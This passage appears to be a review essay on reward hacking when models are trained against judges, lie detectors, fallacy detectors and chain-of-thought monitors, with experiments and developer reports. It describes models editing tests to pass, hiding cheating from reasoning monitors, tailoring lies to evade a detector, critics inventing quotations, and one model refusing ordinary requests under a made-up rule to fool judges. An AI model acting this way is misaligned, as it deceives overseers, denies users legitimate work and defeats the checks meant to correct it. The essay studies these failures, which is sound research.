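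*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tested debates without training any models on them, found two similar conditions. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) stayed stable for much longer with a critic than without one. With debate, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, about two points above the baseline, and stayed near that peak as training continued. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. The researchers consider the stability more important than the two-point gain. Their estimate that debate almost certainly had the higher peak is overconfident because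 it treats several attempts at the same question as independent.

In one debate, the solver based its answer on a value that the quantities in the problem could never take. The critic explained this in fewer than 100 words, and the judge rejected the solution. By late in training, the solver had stopped impersonating the judge but still took shortcuts.

A critic alone helped less with a weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in under fifty words. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy nearly to the level reached with the standard judge and one critique.

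### Critics who exploit the judge

The critic also has an incentive to win by style. In preliminary runs without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias towards long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs. The main results depend on limiting critiques to 50–150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake.

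Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. It sometimes criticized trivial ambiguities in the problem, and against the weaker judge it regularly invented quotations from the solution. In one version, its instructions were to confirm correct solutions and not to mislead the judge, but by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, because doing so earned no reward.

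Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. After training, developers would use only the solver's first answer, so they can accept a dishonest critic as long as the solver improves. This seems reasonable for mathematics. But with everyday arguments, a critic that could get the climatologist version rejected by wrongly calling it a fallacious appeal to authority would teach the solver to avoid citing experts, just as a detector's false positives would.

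A separate test suggests that honest criticism is hard to learn from the judge's reactions. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or the critic's arguments may have changed them too rarely.

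Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent project on easier mathematics problems, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Results differ on whether the critic has to learn alongside the solver. In the DeepMind experiment, fixed critics did no better than the baseline. But in another project, which selected among several drafts instead of training, optimising the critic added little.

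Kenton and colleagues checked only final answers, which is the largest gap between their work and the case of fallacies. A solver can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and they instructed the judge to decide on the answer alone. So the experiment shows that an opponent can keep a model's answers accurate when the model is rewarded for convincing the judge, but it doesn't measure whether the inferences improved. They also expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be considerably harder to catch on subjective questions.

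### Training the checker on convincing mistakes

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried improving the checker itself. A large model from the GPT-4 family (the prover) solved grade-school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one (the verifier) predicted whether each solution was correct. The researchers instructed the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", and rewarded it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the sneaky role. After each round, they trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions.

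The verifiers became harder to fool. Wrong solutions from early rounds had several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to have a single subtle flaw. People given 45 seconds per solution got better at judging the helpful prover's work. They seemed to get worse at judging the sneaky prover's, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer, but that model's solutions eventually became almost unreadable. Researchers call the helpful prover's loss of accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid it by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. The solutions became clearer without any loss of accuracy, although the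 work did not include a study with human readers. The translator is meant to reword solutions, but its reward favours faithful translations, so a faulty solution should still look faulty.

Retraining a fallacy detector on the latest reworded fallacies would follow the same plan, but both roles in the original game depended on known answers. For arguments, people would have to judge each inference instead.

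### Rubrics

Another approach gives the judge a rubric, a list of specific criteria that a good answer should meet. A detector that worked through Walton's critical questions would be using such a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak checker (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) applying the rubric. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the answers against the same criteria.

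At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit and calculated what share of them, weighted by importance, all three frontier models rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate.

| Checker used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

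Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the panel on 82.9% of the medical criteria. By the end of training, about two thirds of the new credit it gave on medical questions was for criteria that every panel member had marked as failed. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini lost a quarter of its earlier improvement on an outside medical benchmark.

The checkers made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when they inferred something the answer didn't state, or when the answer was only close to what the criterion required. Any of these mistakes could lead a checker to accept the talk-show host as a source. If a criterion required a named source with expertise in climate science, the checker might give credit for the name alone, infer expertise from the word "respected", or treat years of presenting the weather as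 close enough. The mix of mistakes barely changed during training and barely differed between the two checkers, so the stronger one seems to have had the same weaknesses to a lesser degree.

A stronger checker also can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Even after training with GPT-OSS-120B, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded including particular content, which encouraged the model to make more claims. A list of critical questions could have the same effect if it rewarded a model for mentioning evidence without penalising bad evidence.

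Several other 2026 papers try to find or prevent these problems. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to see when a model begins to exploit them. The same method could show which stylistic biases matter most, which reading a trained model's output can only suggest. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits some criteria at random during training so that the model can't adapt to one fixed list, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training.

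### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that reasons at length might detect superficial tricks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on general chatbot requests in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some of these judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately. They then trained language models to get high scores from each judge.

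Every judge that scored without reasoning first led to severe reward hacking by the end of training. Larger judges of this kind only delayed it, and a rubric did not prevent it. But models trained with the best reasoning judges kept earning higher scores from the large model too. Ordinary tests of the judges would not have predicted this difference, because one judge with a rubric and no reasoning agreed with the large model slightly more closely (89.7, where 100 is perfect agreement) than a reasoning judge did (89.3).

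When Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring answers, however, they found that one model had learned to deceive both judges. It declined ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and added text praising its own refusal. All 100 answers they inspected used this strategy, and it still worked after they rewrote the large model's instructions to warn against it. On a separate benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the deceptive model beat its reference opponent in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

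A developer who uses a second, stronger model to check for disguised fallacies could make the same mistake. In this experiment, the model learned a trick that worked on two judges it had never trained against, and the researchers discovered it only by reading the answers.

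## Experiments that train models against reasoning monitors and lie detectors

A developer doesn't have to trust a second judge if the task provides a way to check whether the model misbehaved. Two experiments from 2025 used such tasks. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues rewarded a model at OpenAI for passing software tests without triggering a monitor that read its reasoning, and they could restore the original tests to see whether the model had cheated. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave trained models using a lie detector on questions whose true answers the researchers knew. In both experiments, training with the checker improved the models' behaviour under some conditions and led them to evade the checker under others.

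### Cheating on software tests

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Another model can check this text for signs of misconduct. Baker and colleagues first tried this while OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced model. Their monitor was GPT-4o, given an instruction but no extra training.

The model in training had found two ways to avoid the tests on nearly every coding task. A simple text search could find both afterwards, so the researchers could measure the monitor's recall, the share of real cases it caught. Recall was 95% when the monitor read the chain of thought as well as the model's actions, but only 60% when it read the actions and outputs alone. A fallacy detector that sees only a finished argument is like the monitor without access to the chain of thought.

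At that stage the monitor's verdicts did not affect the reward. To find out what would happen if they did, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model on tasks with a deliberate weakness. Each task supplied a small codebase with some failing tests, and the model earned its reward if all the tests passed. It was told not to edit the tests, but nothing prevented it from doing so.

The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed all the tests as the model had left them but failed at least one of the original tests. A genuine fix passes both versions. The measure misses other kinds of cheating, such as code that just returns the values the tests expect, so it gives a lower bound on cheating. It was still a reasonable guide, because editing the tests was the easiest cheat to learn.

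In the baseline run, the reward depended only on the tests. The model cheated more as training continued, and its chain of thought usually made the intention obvious. The monitor in this experiment read only the chain of thought, yet by halfway through training it caught almost all the cheating. Its recall rose because the model cheated more openly, not because anyone had improved the monitor.

In the second run, the model earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no alarm. Throughout training, this model solved more tasks honestly than the baseline model and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. This is obfuscated reasoning, in which the model continues the behaviour but its chain of thought no longer shows the intent or basis for it.

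The penalty therefore did some good, but a developer who couldn't restore the original tests would have seen the alarms almost stop and might have concluded that the cheating had stopped too. Although the baseline model behaved worse, the monitor's reports about it were accurate.

### Discarding flagged attempts instead

The monitor can also be used as a filter, without any training. The model attempts a task repeatedly, and a script keeps the first attempt the monitor accepts. Baker and colleagues simulated this with up to 32 attempts per task, using both models at successive stages of training.

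Early on, the model trained against the monitor was the better choice because it produced more genuine solutions than the filtered baseline, and its accepted attempts were no more likely to be cheats. About a quarter of the way through training, however, cheats quickly became more common among its accepted attempts but stayed rare among the baseline's. Filtering this model's attempts made almost no difference because it had already learned to produce ones that the monitor accepted.

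By midway through training, the monitor often rejected all 32 of the filtered baseline's attempts. This left the developer with no solution, which is inconvenient, but the developer would at least notice the problem.

Baker and colleagues could have stopped training at the best moment because they had a separate measure of cheating. They doubt that a developer without one could tell when obfuscation begins. A developer with a fallacy detector but no independent check would have the same difficulty. Filtering drafts with the detector does not change how the model writes, but some of the fallacies the detector misses will still reach readers.

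The monitor's restricted access limits how far the result extends. The model's edits to the tests plainly showed the cheating, but Baker and colleagues deliberately withheld them from the monitor to isolate the effect of pressure on the chain of thought. They say that such simple cheats could escape detection only because of this restriction. More complicated cheats may require explicit reasoning and so be harder to conceal, although the researchers expect stronger models to need less written reasoning for them.

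In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) found that penalising particular strings in a model's reasoning changed the words it used but not its method of solving the task.

### Rewards for undetected lies

Cundy and Gleave studied answers instead of reasoning. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, according to the background, an app recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The deceptive answer is no. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background directly contradicts it, which leaves little room for dispute.

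The lie detector was a simple classifier that read the model's activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it processes text. The researchers trained it on 5% of the examples, ran it on the rest, and assigned a reward to each answer.

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector missed | +2 |
| Truthful answer | +1 |
| Lie that the detector caught | −1 |

These rewards represent a situation in which ordinary raters like a convenient lie better than the truth unless the detector alerts someone to it. The best possible strategy was therefore to lie every time and never be caught. To imitate human choices between a truthful answer and a lie, the researchers used

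$$P(\text{rater prefers the lie}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

which gives an undetected lie a 73% chance of beating the truth. They then trained models on these choices, mostly Llama-3.1-8B, and had GPT-4o classify the models' new answers as truthful or deceptive. GPT-4o agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so small differences between the results below may not mean much.

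| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The difference between the first two rows is too large for GPT-4o's mistakes to explain. Before this training, Llama lied in about 22% of its answers, often where, according to the background, somebody was forcing it to lie. The model trained with the better detector therefore lied less often than the original model.

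The 93% is more surprising than it may look. Suppose a model told lies without knowing which ones the detector would miss. If the detector caught a share t of them, the average lie would earn

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

A truthful answer earns 1, so lying at random earns more only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. At a detection rate of 57%, the average lie would earn about 0.29. The model must therefore have learned to tell the particular kinds of lies that this detector missed. These figures are approximate because the rewards during training came from a reward model that had learned from the simulated choices. Similarly, a fallacy detector could catch enough fallacies that the average one earns less than a sound argument, yet still miss a kind that earns more and that the model could find.

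Cundy and Gleave found that the detector relied partly on the syntax of an answer and that adversarial phrasing could fool it, even though it read the model's activations and not just the text.

### What made the models honest or evasive

Under GRPO, the trained models' honesty changed abruptly with the detector's recall. When the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies, the models lied in more than 85% of their answers. Models with one, three and eight billion parameters all ended up mostly honest when it caught more than 90%.

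Exploration, or how freely a model tries out its own answers during training, also made a large difference. GRPO scores answers that the model writes during training, so the model can discover what gets past the detector. It can't do this with DPO, which uses a fixed set of answer pairs. At realistic levels of recall, models trained with DPO lied in fewer than 25% of their answers. Lying rose gradually as the detector got worse, which suggests that these models learned how often raters preferred lies but not how to tailor a lie to the detector.

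This may be relevant to the experiment by Mouchel and colleagues, whose FIPO method also trained a model on fixed pairs of arguments. The model had little chance to search for wording that would get past a checker, but it could still have learned surface cues from the pairs.

The third influence was the penalty for drifting from the starting model. When the detector caught about 68% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. When the detector caught 91%, the strength of the penalty mattered much less. As the theory predicts, a drift penalty helps only if the starting model already behaves well. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers now tend to use weaker drift penalties when they train reasoning models, so this protection may not be available in practice.

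Fallacy detectors vary widely in recall. Singh's retrained classifier missed few fallacies, while the two Touché systems missed about a third of the less explicit ones. Recall alone doesn't determine whether a detector falls in the honest or evasive range, because Cundy and Gleave expect the tipping point between them to depend on the data, and it must also depend on how much reward an undetected fault receives. In their experiment, a more accurate reward model raised the tipping point, so training that exploits the detector more efficiently needs a better detector.

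### When false alarms cost something

In the main experiment, a careful reviewer was supposed to check every flagged answer, so a truthful answer kept its reward even if the detector flagged it by mistake. Because checking every flagged answer takes a lot of work, Cundy and Gleave also tried a version that required less work, in which the detector's result was final and a truthful answer flagged by mistake was penalized as much as a detected lie.

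Training with detectors that caught 80–90% of lies still produced mostly honest models, but lying became more common again when detectors caught more than 90%. The lie detector could catch more than 99% of lies only by flagging over 10% of truthful answers, and these false alarms may have helped the reward model learn what the detector responded to. The increase in lying is a preliminary result, and one unusually deceptive model at 95% accounts for part of it.

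A developer who used a fallacy detector's verdicts directly as a reward would be following the cheaper version. Judging by Singh and colleagues' tests, fallacy detectors would probably also raise more false alarms than this lie detector did. Lowering a detector's threshold to catch more fallacies would presumably increase the number of false alarms further.

### Monitors that read only the finished output

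In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a closer parallel to fallacy detection. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, that wrote no chain of thought, so a monitor that read text could judge only the finished output. They ran each experiment ten times with the training data in different orders.

Each of the three tasks had a loophole. In the programming task, the model could replace the function that tested its code. In the medical task, it could agree with a patient's mistaken guess at a diagnosis, which earned half the reward of a correct answer. In the biography task, the reward counted the number of facts as well as their accuracy, so the model could increase its reward by adding many false ones. Adding false facts is much like inventing a climatologist to support a claim about dry summers.

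On the programming task, the researchers first tried a simple penalty for flagged answers. The monitor was either a probe, which reads activations as the lie detector did, or a larger language model acting as a judge. Both monitors had looked accurate before training, but in most runs the model still learned to cheat.

Wong and colleagues compared real monitors with artificial ones that gave the correct verdict 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random. The artificial monitors did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. Random mistakes contain no pattern for a model to exploit, so the result fits Gupta and Joshi's conclusion about checkers.

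The researchers also estimated what cheating was worth. With the 90% artificial monitor, a cheat earned 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. These figures follow if passing the tests earns 3 points, code that compiles earns 0.5, a flag costs 3, and honest attempts succeed 35% of the time:

$$\text{cheat: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8 \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.35 \times 3 + 0.5 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

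If honest attempts succeeded only 20% of the time, the two would be worth the same. This may explain why easier problems helped. With no monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hard problems but in only 60% of runs on the easy ones. The corresponding quantity for arguments is how often the model's attempts at repair succeed, since a model that can rarely find a real expert to cite has less reason to look for one.

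Four language models judged a fixed set of answers about equally well, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy once training began. The trained model solved 19.4% of test problems when GLM 5.1 was the judge and 12.7% when Qwen3 235B was. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 but made GLM 5.1 worse, which doesn't clearly support the advantage Liu and colleagues found for reasoning judges.

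In three of the runs with Qwen3 as the judge, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 43% during training. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30–34% on the same outputs. The model being trained had apparently found weaknesses that the judges shared. A developer who uses a different language model to check for reworded fallacies may therefore get too favourable a result.

Weak penalties hardly reduced cheating. Stronger ones reduced it more, but with probes they also came with more evasion. When the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. Discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them stopped the model's activations from shifting to evade the probe, though the model could still learn to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start.

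### Better results with better monitors

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They made the monitors flag more readily, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. They discarded flagged answers when they used probes.

In the medical task, the improved judge reduced agreement with wrong diagnoses by 23.2 percentage points compared with training without a monitor. This brought it down to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and the answers were just as accurate. In the biography task, a simple judge had no effect, while the improved one reduced the rate of reward hacking by 86.2 points. The improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of the faults in its own training data but only about 30% of those that appeared during the model's training.

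These are the best results against the idea that training with a monitor must lead to evasion. But they come from a single small model, and the loopholes were clear enough for the researchers to label every answer. Some of the advice also applies poorly to arguments. Flagging more readily causes more false alarms. In a programming task, these mostly waste some good attempts, but with arguments they can teach a model to stop citing experts.

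### The same monitor score with different behaviour

Zhou and Tao (2026) show in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that a good score may reveal little about an individual training run. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on programming problems with one test the model could see and others it could not. They counted a solution as a cheat if it passed the visible test but failed at least one hidden test.

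Two of their monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, because cheats in this task tended to be available at the start. One checked five points in the reasoning and the other checked one. The researchers penalised early commitment and, with each monitor, trained three models that differed only in random seed.

| Monitor | Median monitor score after training | Attempts that cheated | Attempts that passed every test |
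|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 98.4% | 0.0% |
| Five points, first run | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| Five points, second run | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| Five points, third run | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
| One point, first run | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| One point, second run | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| One point, third run | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% |

Only the hidden tests distinguished the good runs from the bad ones. All six models trained with these monitors had a median score of zero, the best possible, but three cheated in 9–16% of attempts and the other three in 88–94%. Average scores were no more helpful, since among the models trained with the one-point monitor, the one that cheated most had the lowest average.

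A third monitor, a probe, also gave scores near zero, although all three models trained with it cheated in at least 95% of attempts. It failed for a different reason. The researchers had validated the probe at one position in the text, but the training program read it at another, where it gave almost the same value regardless of what the model did. A monitor can therefore flag little because it was set up wrongly, as well as because the model behaved well or evaded detection.

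Three runs per monitor show that both outcomes can occur, but are too few to estimate how often. The penalty also made low scores easy to achieve, because it compared each attempt only with others on the same problem, and the researchers used a very weak drift penalty. Zhou and Tao note that a broader study by Taufeeque and colleagues found honest behaviour when the drift penalty and the detector penalty were both strong enough, which agrees with Cundy and Gleave's results. Still, because results varied between runs, a developer can't assume that a recipe that once produced honest arguments will do so again.

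### Making the reasoning informative again

Obfuscation may be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to pass visible programming tests while evading a chain-of-thought monitor. They picked a version that cheated often and seldom revealed it. It cheated on 86.3% of problems, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheats. Baker and colleagues found a similar combination, but the researchers chose this version for its obfuscation, so its results aren't evidence of how often such models arise.

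They then trained it further with a reward that used neither the monitor nor any labels for cheating. For each problem, the model wrote n chains of thought, each followed by an output. Let L be the length of the i-th output, and let p_k be the probability that the model gives to that output after the k-th chain. The reward for the i-th chain was then

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L}\,\log\frac{p_i}{(p_1 + \cdots + p_n)/n}$$

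If the output is equally likely after each of the n chains of thought, the fraction equals 1 and the reward is zero. The reward is high when an output is likely after its own chain and unlikely after the others, so that the reasoning helps predict what the model does. One version also limited how far training could change the outputs that follow from a given chain.

| Model | Problems on which it cheated | Problems it really solved | Cheats the monitor caught | Other attempts flagged by mistake |
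|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After, without the constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| After, with the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the constraint, undetected cheats fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%, though more than half of the cheats that remained still went undetected. The monitor became more useful because the model revealed more of its cheating and because it cheated less. Anwar and colleagues call these two routes revelation and replacement, and their reward doesn't favour either.

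Nobody appears to have tried this with arguments. If a model reasons before it writes, a reward of this kind might make it more likely to mention in its reasoning that its only source is a talk-show host. A reader of the reasoning would then know about the weakness even if the model disguised it in the finished argument.

### How well the comparison fits arguments

The most important difference is that a reworded fallacy remains in the text, while a model can leave its intention to cheat out of its chain of thought altogether, so that no reader can recover it from the reasoning alone. In the dry-summers example, the phrase "as one of the country's most respected broadcasters has explained" may get past a detector, but an attentive reader can still see that a claim about rainfall depends on a broadcaster's word.

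Baker and colleagues call reasoning faithful, with respect to some property of the model's behaviour, if it contains all the information needed to predict that property. They call it legible to a particular monitor if that monitor can use the information. If one monitor fails and another succeeds, the information was present but not legible to the first. Most reworded fallacies should be failures of this kind, which a better monitor can correct. If every available monitor fails, the information may be missing, or it may be present but illegible to all of them.

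Some disguised arguments do lack the information needed to detect the fallacy. "A leading authority has explained that summers will keep getting drier" leaves out that the authority is a talk-show host, and a version that cites an invented climatologist replaces that fact with a false one. A better reader can notice that the source is unnamed or ask for a reference, but can't tell from the text whether the source is an expert. These cases resemble obfuscated reasoning more closely, and checking the argument requires evidence from outside it.

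The incentives may also differ. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, cheating helped the model pass the tests, and in Cundy and Gleave's, an undetected lie received twice the reward of the truth. A fallacy detector alone doesn't reward fallacies, so a model trained only to avoid flags gains nothing by keeping a bad inference, though it may keep one if changing a few words is enough to avoid the flag. The rewards conflict when another part of the reward favours the fault, as it did for the prosecutor models that Wei and colleagues trained to persuade a juror. Zhou and Tao cite work by Kaufmann and colleagues in which such conflicts preserved unwanted behaviour while suppressing discussion of it. The results on monitors and lie detectors are therefore most relevant to a developer who combines a fallacy detector with a reward for persuasiveness or confidence.

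Models evaded monitors that read their final outputs in most of Wong and colleagues' runs with simple penalties. This suggests that models could also learn to reword arguments to pass a fallacy detector, even though a clumsy disguise could make an argument less persuasive. That risk is smaller when a model obfuscates its chain of thought, because users often never see it. The chain of thought may also become less informative even if the detector reads only the finished argument, since Wong and colleagues cite evidence that training against output-only monitors can obfuscate the reasoning.

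It is clearly harder to find out what happened when the output is an argument. Baker and colleagues could undo the edits to the tests, and Cundy and Gleave could compare each answer with the background information. No equally simple check exists for an inference, and Helwe and colleagues found that people often disagree about which fallacy a text contains. A model that had learned to reword its fallacies could therefore go unnoticed for longer than one that edits its own tests.

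## What developers report about pressure on reasoning text

Baker and colleagues' experiment, in which a model learned to hide its cheating from a monitor, influenced how OpenAI says it trains its models. When the company published the results in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), it advised developers not to put strong optimisation pressure directly on the chains of thought of their most advanced models. By March 2026, OpenAI was describing this as an ongoing commitment for its own frontier models in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

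To keep the commitment, a developer has to hide the chain of thought from its graders, the language models that read a transcript and score it for the reward. The graders can still score the answer and the model's actions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company was "fairly confident" there had been no significant direct grading of the reasoning.

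This rule would still allow a fallacy detector as a reward if the detector read only the finished argument. No developer seems to have said publicly that it uses a fallacy detector, or a general checker of reasoning quality, as a reward. Some may use one anyway, since companies disclose little about their rewards. Their public reports concern reasoning text and bear only indirectly on reworded arguments.

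### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI introduced a set of monitorability tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a particular property of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. Like legibility, it depends on the monitor as well as the model.

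The tests need known answers, which Guan and colleagues get in three ways. They may add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and ask the monitor whether the addition influenced the model's answer. They may choose problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of a handful of theorems, and ask the monitor which steps the model took. Or they may use tasks where the outcome shows what the model did. For example, if a coding task is impossible but the model's code passes all the task's tests, the model must have cheated.

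The score multiplies two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR is the share the monitor flags among cases that have the property, and TNR is the share it passes among cases that don't. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Unlike F1, the score doesn't change merely because one model misbehaves more often than another. Singh's fallacy classifier would score 0.30 (0.84 × 0.36) before the extra training pairs and 0.70 (0.953 × 0.733) after them.

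In the first results, longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and answers. The tests detected models that the researchers had deliberately trained to obfuscate. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not materially lower the scores. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so outsiders can run many of the same tests.

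### Measuring controllability

OpenAI also measures controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about its own chain of thought. The tests pair benchmark problems with instructions to avoid certain relevant words, use only lowercase letters or add a given word to every sentence, for example. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't reshape its reasoning on request may also be unable to disguise it from a monitor. But the score is only a proxy for that ability, since a model following a harmless formatting instruction isn't trying to evade anything.

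Rewording an argument to pass a fallacy detector is similar to solving a problem while avoiding certain words. In March 2026, models were bad at doing this in their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives an example in which GPT-5.2 was supposed to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, noticed the mistake and then used it four more times. The models had far more control over their final outputs, where they followed such instructions 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. A fallacy detector that reads finished arguments therefore never had the protection that models' poor control of their reasoning gave to monitors that read it.

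OpenAI's scores for named models have risen sharply since then.

| Model | Length of the chains of thought | Share the model controlled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750–1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750–1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 750–1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

A token is a word or part of a word. Longer chains are harder to control, so the first figure isn't directly comparable with the others. Models from other companies have also scored above zero. The highest score in the March study was 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI put the maximum for the current frontier models it tested at 15.4%, presumably because it no longer counted Claude 3.7 Sonnet as current.

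In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra alternated upper- and lowercase letters throughout its reasoning about a physics problem and still got the answer right. In another, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which was about a historical official. It described a sunlit desk and a mug, then answered correctly. The question evidently didn't require written reasoning, so the chain of thought could be about something else.

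### Graders that saw the reasoning by mistake

Developers have sometimes graded reasoning text without meaning to. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, summarises several cases at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The largest, reported in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, was a technical error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of that model's training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

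An earlier error had let graders see the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders also saw Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to prevent this. Anthropic returned to the subject in its August 2026 risk report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Redwood gives no measurement of how these errors affected the models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he suspects the errors aren't the main reason. He thinks the models don't distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their output, so training that rewards good output also shapes the reasoning, even if the graders can't see the chain of thought.

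Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding accidental grading of its models' chains of thought during training. OpenAI then built a system to search its past training runs for graded chains of thought, and found some. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete records of the model's attempts). Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's account.

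OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably had little effect. Seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the model's monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. The company also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that its monitorability score was unaffected. If the two runs differed only in what the graders could see, comparing them gives much better evidence about cause than a before-and-after comparison. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

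Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI but pointed out that a weak effect could still matter in a very large training run. Suppose that seeing the reasoning changed a grader's score 1% of the time, which OpenAI's comparison couldn't rule out. If the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, as Redwood speculates, the number affected could be as high as

$$0.01 \times 0.015 \times 10^{13} = 1.5 \times 10^{9}$$

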